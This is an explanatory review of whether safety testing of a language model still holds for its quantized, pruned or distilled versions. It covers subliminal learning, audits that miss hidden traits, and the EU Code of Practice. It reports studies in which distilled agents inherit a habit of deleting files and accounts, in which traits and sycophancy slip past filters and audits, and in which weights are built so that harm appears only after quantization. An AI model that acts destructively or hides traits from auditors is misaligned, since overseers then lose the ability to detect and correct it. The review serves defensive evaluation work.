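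The size of the increase depends heavily on the benchmark. For the Llama student trained with the template, the rate rose only from 3.0% to 5.0% on AdvBench but more than tripled on HarmBench.

Budathoki and colleagues' follow-up experiment suggests that the main cause is teacher and student using the same format, though they conclude that it is the student's template. Llama's HarmBench rate stayed close to the original 12.2% when only the student used the chat template (13.4%) or only the teacher did (11.4%). It was much higher when both used the chat template (39.8%) or both used plain text (29.8%). Gemma's jump to 51.4% on SORRY-Bench also occurred only when both used the chat template. Perhaps mismatched formats weaken the distillation as a whole, so the student keeps its refusals because it learns less overall.

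### Distillation that added safety

Two other methods made models safer by using an altered version of the student as the teacher. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates the teacher by adding a refusal direction to the student's activations, which makes it refuse every request, even harmless ones. The unaltered student then writes replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. The training applies only to the 50 tokens most strongly associated with refusing, to disturb the student's other abilities as little as possible.

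| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point or rose slightly. None of these twelve benchmarks is designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that only sound alarming, which are an obvious risk with a teacher that refuses everything. Such a teacher would also be useless as a reference, because a student that matched it perfectly would refuse every request.

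Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, instead prompt a frozen copy of the model, telling it that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the replies that a separate safety classifier accepts and train the model to give such replies without the instruction. The training data also includes the model's own replies to harmless prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers fell from 52.7% to 28.7% on HarmBench and from 36.1% to 9.6% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%. The student is much safer than it was before training, but a 28.7% rate of harmful answers would fail most fixed standards.

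The theory behind ThinkSafe suggests why a model's own replies make good training data. Let p be the model's distribution over replies to a prompt, α the probability that one of its replies passes the safety classifier, and p⁺ its distribution over passing replies only. For any training distribution r made up of passing replies:

KL(r, p) = −log α + KL(r, p⁺)

If half of the model's replies pass, the first term is log 2, or 0.69, regardless of where the training data comes from. The second term is zero only if r equals p⁺, so training on replies from an outside teacher that words its refusals differently requires a larger change to the model. Adding the instruction to refuse also makes the second term positive, but it produces enough passing replies when the model rarely refuses without it. Lee and colleagues caution that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good results.

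Training on replies from an outside teacher has had mixed results. Training Qwen3-4B on SafeChain, a set of safe replies from a larger model, raised its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 41.2%. But STAR-1, which also uses a larger teacher, cut Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 36.1% to 7.7%, though the trained model refused 10.8% of harmless prompts. Knowing that the teacher or the training replies are safe is evidently not enough to predict whether the student will be safe.

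### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

1. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells a model that it loves a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
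2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on these numbers.
5. They ask this student for its favorite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

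The student often names the animal its teacher favored. The effect was even stronger for politicians. A Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, while one trained on numbers from a teacher that favored him did so in about 78%. But students named a few animals less often after the training, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the content of the data may not matter. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is toward the teacher, take the dot product with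 Δ:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This quantity is never negative, so the step moves the student toward the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs. The theorem doesn't determine how much of the trait transfers. It also requires the student and teacher to share starting weights, and experiments have found reliable transfer mainly between copies of the same model.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found the same effect with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless preference for animals. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "delet" or "purg". When given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, students trained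 on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Comparing the student only with its earlier self would exaggerate the teacher's influence. A student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also chose destruction first 16.4% of the time, because the short plans had taught it to act immediately. The researchers therefore added a control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. In a test where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, the results were:

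| Model | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control student is a useful fourth reference because it separates the teacher's influence from the effects of the training itself. A result for one student may not hold for another trained with a different seed. In the single-step test, three training runs with different seeds gave destructive-first rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

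### The steering-vector explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. They calculated one for the teacher:

v_teacher = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

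They calculated a similar vector for the student from the change in its activations during training, and it increasingly pointed in the same direction as the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the preference without any training. Undoing the student's shift along this vector removed more than half of the effect. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

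On this account, the vector for "loves owls" also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of owls. In another model, the same preference has a different vector that affects numbers differently, which explains why the trait rarely transfers between models. As a check, the researchers had one model predict another's number sequences. A vector from OLMo, an open model from another family, made OLMo's predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

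The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, the better an animal's vector worked when added directly to Qwen, the more the student tended to acquire the preference for that animal (correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

Subliminal learning may not occur in every kind of distillation. These experiments used LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of additional weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues agree that subliminal learning occurred only with LoRA-style training. This reassures only developers who train all the weights, and LoRA is very common. The finding also doesn't apply to the ordinary loss of refusals. Gemma's unsafe rate still rose to 19.8%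 when Zhang and colleagues trained all its weights on o1-mini's replies.

### Why clean training data can't clear a student

Subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that shows no visible sign of it, so filters and auditors that look for such signs can miss it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Dang and colleagues had a language model check 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one, and students trained on the remaining plans still chose destruction first 41.8% of the time.

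The filter may even add to the problem. It kept nearly all of the control teachers' plans but only 64 to 245 of the deleting teacher's 400, depending on the run. The student could learn something from which tasks remain, although larger models picked up the deleting habit even when the filter kept most of the data.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tried to remove the trait more directly by taking the name of a favored company or other entity out of the training targets. The student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. The teacher's preference had also raised the probabilities of related tokens, and the student learned the preference from those.

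A developer therefore has to test the student itself, and a behavioral test can reveal only the behaviors it covers. Asking the student about its favorite animals, for example, won't reveal a habit of deleting files. Knowing one of the teacher's traits isn't enough to decide what to test for, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that transfer spreads across clusters of related traits.

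A tester can ask the right question and still miss a trait if the setting is wrong. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With that system prompt, the student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its replies. With Qwen's usual system prompt, it did so in only 0.9%. With no system prompt, the figure was 13.0%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Testers should therefore try the system prompts and formats used in training as well as those that users will encounter.

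### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Some recent methods can be used without knowing the trait in advance. Madl's software compares a student with an earlier version of itself and flags tokens whose probability has risen unusually. This detects preferences that show up in a single word, but not habits such as sycophancy. Students acquired sycophancy at about 63% of the teacher's strength even after Madl had excluded words of agreement and correction from the training, and four different audits failed to detect it.

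Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, search the weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, has the suspect teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks and trains a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes that serve a task should vary. STIFLE therefore looks for the most consistent direction:

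estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average weight change)

The matrix S describes how the weight changes vary across datasets. If the trait and the task skills vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the average of each by its variance. In this invented example with four datasets, the task skill dominates the average change, but the trait dominates after the division.

| Part of the weight change | Size in each dataset | Average | Variance | Average / variance |
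| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trait | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Task skill | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

Egan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, computer code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight change for the tenth. Subtracting the right amount removed the preference without harming performance on the task. When they subtracted roughly five to eight times the full amount, the model began to mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An auditor could use this to discover the trait without guessing it first.

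Egan and colleagues describe STIFLE as a screening procedure, not a certificate. It returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, and someone then has to recognize what that direction does. An animal's name in an answer about France is easy to notice, but a tendency to delete files would probably show only if the auditor gave the model files to delete. The method also assumes that the trait affects every dataset in a similar way. In the experiments, the same system prompt produced the preference for every task, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

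Developers can also limit which traits a student picks up without knowing what those traits are. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalize the student for moving away from an earlier version of itself, with a penalty that weakens during training. Five students learned to solve math problems from teachers with animal preferences. The probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.9 with the penalty. Math accuracy rose by nearly the same amount, 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. But the penalty only reduces the transfer, and in Gemma-3-4B the probability still rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 without the penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that traits can appear and fade again during training, so testing one saved version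 doesn't cover earlier or later versions from the same run.

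## What a test of one version shows about the version people use

A developer who tests one version of a model and releases another is relying on an argument, usually an unwritten one:

1. Tests have shown that the reference model is safe enough.
2. The compressed model is equivalent to the reference model in a stated sense.
3. That sense of equivalence covers the safety property that matters.
4. The compressed file and settings that the developer tested are the ones people use.
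5. Therefore, the model people use is safe enough.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a compressed model can stay within two percentage points of the reference model and still miss a fixed standard that the reference model only just meets. For the conclusion to follow, the reference model must also beat the standard by at least the largest drop the developer allows from compression.

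### How much room the reference model leaves

Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA call this margin a budget. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) requires a trained model to beat the limit on every performance measure by at least the error that implementing it on an aircraft computer may add.

The same rule works for refusals, but sampling error reduces the budget. If a reference model refuses 96% of 320 test prompts, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. If the standard is 90%, the developer can count on a budget of about four points rather than six.

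The main objection to premise 1 is that the original tests may have missed some faults. The comparison with the compressed model usually reuses the same prompts and judge, so it will miss the same faults. If compression leaves those faults unchanged, they are an objection to releasing the reference model at all, not to compressing it. But compression could also worsen a fault that neither test covers.

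### Losses that add up

For a language model, the evidence for premise 2 is usually a non-inferiority test, which covers only prompts like those in its sample. A developer can meet that objection by stating the limits along with the result, for example that refusals of blunt English requests fell by less than two points. A less obvious problem is that the losses allowed at successive steps add up, as in the earlier example of three two-point steps:

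| Version | Lowest refusal rate that passes | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96% | 4% |
| With rounded weights | 94% | 6% |
| Then pruned | 92% | 8% |
| Then with a rounded KV cache | 90% | 10% |

Each version is within two points of the one before it, but the last answers two and a half times as many harmful requests as the original. If a company compared each month's build only with the previous month's and allowed a two-point increase each time, the share of harmful requests answered could rise by 24 points in a year. Three tests at the 5% level also carry up to a 15% risk of at least one wrong approval.

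Few steps will lower the refusal rate by the full margin, and some may raise it. But a developer who always picks the smallest file that still passes will tend to lose nearly the full margin at each step.

Comparing the final version directly with the original avoids both problems and takes fewer prompts. If each of the three steps changes 5% of the labels, the final version can differ from the original on at most 15% of prompts. A direct test with a two-point margin therefore needs at most about 2,320 prompts, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Separate tests would need a margin of two thirds of a point for each step to give the same guarantee, which takes about 6,960 prompts per step.

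Adding up the margins works only if each test starts from the result of the previous step. If a developer tests rounded weights alone and a rounded cache alone, each against the original, the two results don't establish how the combination behaves. Suppose every harmful prompt lies three units above a model's threshold for refusing, and each change lowers every prompt by two units. The model still refuses all the prompts after either change alone, but refuses none of them after both. The developer therefore has to test the combination that people will use.

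### Whether the test covers the right property

Premise 3 fails if the test measures something other than the behavior at risk. In the opinion piece *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that this happens routinely. He compared several open models at different precisions. The quantized versions still refused harmful requests but not harmless ones, and they still chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. But when he asked open questions in eight languages, such as one from a landlord with late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged, about one answer in four contained a stereotype.

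These figures are weaker evidence against compression than they seem, because the share of answers with stereotypes varied only between about 24% and 27% across compression levels, and the essay gives no separate figure for the uncompressed models. Much of the problem may therefore have existed before quantization. Ferrara says that whether more compression means more bias depends on the judge. His results are better evidence that short tests miss stereotypes in long answers, which would undermine premise 1 as well as premise 3.

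A developer can answer this objection for any named behavior by choosing the property first and then testing it directly. For example, a test of refusal in Korean must use Korean prompts, and a test of stereotyping in long answers must have the model write long answers. For behaviors nobody has thought of, the only general answer is to prove a tight limit on how much the two models' probability distributions over whole replies differ, and no one can yet do that for a large language model.

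### The settings that belong to the tested version

Premise 4 is the easiest to check, but checking it takes more detail than a label such as "4-bit" provides. Ferrara reports that the nominal precision of the builds he examined understated their actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14, though he doesn't explain how he measured this. At least five things must be the same in the test and in actual use.

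| What to fix | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Weight format | In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M files kept their refusals far better than AWQ and GPTQ versions with about as many bits |
| Calibration sample | In Singh's tests, a new sample could reverse which of two methods scored higher |
| KV cache precision | The same model lost far more refusals with one 8-bit format than with another |
| Sampling temperature | Prasad and Pal found it a greater risk than 4-bit weights |
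| Serving software, including hardware and batch size | The most probable token can change even when the weights don't |

A developer can specify the first two by publishing a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes if the file changes. The hash also covers the calibration sample, because the sample has already affected the weights in that file. The operator chooses the other three settings when running the model, so the developer has to list them separately.

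Testing the exact file people will use matters even more when the weights come from an unknown source. Seo, Park and Park (2026) explain in *ReQOR* that an attacker can prepare weights so that harmful behavior appears only after quantization. Testing only the high-precision file can't rule out such an attack.

The practical objection to premise 4 is that nobody can test every combination. Five weight formats, three cache precisions, three temperatures and four serving programs already make 180 combinations. If the weights are public, anyone can also make a quantized file that the developer never sees.

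The developer can respond by limiting the claim to a short list of tested combinations and stating that any other combination needs its own test. Testing only the extremes, such as the lowest precision at the highest temperature, is a reasonable way to look for problems, but it doesn't guarantee that everything in between is safer, because refusal rates don't always fall steadily as precision drops. Batch size changes from minute to minute on a busy server, so the tester should let it vary during the test about as much as it does in real use.

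### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has the most developed rules for showing that a trained network survives its conversion into the program that runs on an aircraft. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets out its expectations in a non-binding concept paper on machine learning. Under its objectives, a company seeking approval should:

- document any pruning or quantization after training and assess its effect on the model's behavior;
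- set tolerances for comparing the converted model's outputs with the trained model's;
- list the properties that the conversion has to preserve, and verify that it has preserved them;
- run the converted model on the test data again, and test its stability and robustness;
- assess differences between the training computer and the aircraft computer, unless it has verified all the model's properties on the aircraft computer itself.

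The concept paper also sorts changes by their effect. A change that leaves the outputs within the tolerances counts as part of the conversion. If a change affects behavior or performance, the company has to take the altered model back to the training stage, where it goes through that stage's verification. A new number format could fall into either category. Sorting changes by effect is more sensible than using a rule based on the number of bits, because the number of bits predicts behavior poorly.

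EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, are jointly drafting a more detailed standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its main aim for implementation is "semantics preservation", according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023). Valot and colleagues define this to mean that if the trained model meets all its limits on the test data, the implemented model must meet them too.

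They tried their method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test samples. The strictest requirement was an R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains) of at least 0.83, and the trained model scored 0.841. From this small margin, they calculated a limit of 0.008 on how much any output could change.

| Number format | Largest change in output | Verdict |
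| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | pass |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | pass |
| FP16 | 0.003 | pass |
| BF16 | 0.02 | fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | fail |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but only FP16 passed, and the 14-bit integer format passed with fewer bits than either.

However, the limit of 0.008 is too generous. Its formula uses the trained model's average signed error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model's output is 0.05 too high on one input and 0.05 too low on another, and rounding pushes each output a further 0.008 from the truth. The average signed error is zero, so the formula gives a rise in mean squared error of 0.000064, but the actual rise is 0.000864. R² falls in proportion to this rise. Using the average absolute error instead lowers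 the limit for the weight estimator to about 0.003, which puts FP16 right at the limit. The team could settle the question by calculating R² from the FP16 model's own outputs, which means retesting the converted model.

Valot and colleagues present their method as a compromise between repeating every verification step on the aircraft computer and reproducing the training software's arithmetic exactly. Exact reproduction takes a great deal of work and is good for only one version of that software.

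Even in aviation, regulators and engineers have limited trust in this kind of evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, describes a standard that covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use. The standard also excludes functions above assurance level C, the ones whose failure would be most dangerous. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

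Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA opened consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal, the first of two stages, as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The agency is now moving toward requirements for particular domains, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

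The aviation method needs a correct answer to compare with. A weight estimate is one number, and engineers can say how far off it may be, but refusal has no such measure. Developers of chat models can still borrow the procedure of listing the properties and setting the tolerances beforehand, then testing the converted model on the system that will run it.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU's Code of Practice

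The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter doesn't mention quantization, pruning or distillation, but a compressed model could come under it in two ways.

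The company could treat the compressed model as another version of the original. For risk assessment, the chapter generally uses "model" to mean every version that contributes to the risk, and it explicitly includes widely used versions. The company must describe the versions it offers and any differences in their risks and safeguards. It must also complete a new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines the model's safety case. But the company judges for itself whether a change is that serious, and it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

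The company could also treat the compressed model as a separate model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The chapter sets three conditions for this, which the company applies to each risk separately:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
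- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by independent outside experts, and the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. It still has to give the EU's AI Office a justification for the comparison and allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error.

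Compressed models meet the second condition almost too easily, because compression usually lowers capability scores. Lost refusals matter only under the third condition, which concerns *known* differences and doesn't require a refusal test. A company that never measured refusals after quantization wouldn't know of a difference. Kadadekar found large losses of refusals with little loss of quality in models too small for the Code to cover, but a large model with the same pattern could look similarly safe on capability benchmarks alone.

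The chapter focuses on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Comparing capabilities is reasonable for a model that doesn't know enough to help with such an attack, because losing its refusals does little harm. It isn't enough for a model whose safety case depends on its refusals. If the original knows how to help but usually declines, a compressed version can be much more dangerous without knowing anything new. A company that has read the research on lost refusals could reasonably foresee this problem, in which case it can't ignore it, but for such models the third condition should still explicitly require a refusal test of the compressed version.

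The chapter's requirements for premise 1 are also lenient. A safe reference model doesn't need to have completed the full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter came out. The drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at that time. Each can meet this part of the definition by its release date alone. The company using it as a reference also needs enough information about it and no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

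### Retesting every build, or only some

Ferrara writes that developers evaluate models at full precision, and that the compressed build "inherits the evaluation" and is rarely rechecked. He gives no count of developers, so this is an informed impression. His main request is that evaluations state the precision and configuration of the version tested, so that readers can at least see when people are using a different one.

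The best argument for retesting every build is that the developer no longer has to show that the compressed model is equivalent to the reference model. Each build is tested against the same fixed standard, so losses don't add up from one step to the next. The developer still has to choose the right tests and run them with the right settings. Automated tests cost little to run, and no cheaper measure has reliably predicted which versions lose their refusals.

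The argument is much weaker for tests that need experts. The EU chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of its most serious risks. At 20 days each, one team would need 1,000 business days to test fifty builds in turn. Developers facing that delay might test less thoroughly or put off security fixes that require a new build.

A tiered rule avoids this by reserving the expensive tests for the changes most likely to matter:

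| Change | Minimum test |
| --- | --- |
| New serving software or hardware, same file | Compare replies to a fixed set of prompts, and run the automated safety tests if any label changes beyond the usual noise |
| New quantized file or lower cache precision | Run all automated safety tests, against both the original model and a fixed standard |
| Distillation, or any other further training | Repeat the full evaluation, including expert tests |
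| Any build that fails an automated test | Reject it, or repair it and repeat the full evaluation |

Someone has to decide which changes are minor, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to put every change in the tier that requires the least testing. The table reduces this problem by requiring automated tests for every new file, however small the change seems. These tests reliably catch large losses on the kinds of prompts they cover. A version whose refusal rate has fallen by ten percentage points will almost never pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin and 773 prompts.

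Faults that only experts would find are harder to catch. A developer could give the full evaluation to a few randomly chosen builds that passed the automated tests, but this would often miss such faults. If 5 of 50 builds are faulty and experts examine 5 at random, they will examine at least one faulty build only 42% of the time. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer should therefore release fewer builds and put each of them through the full evaluation.
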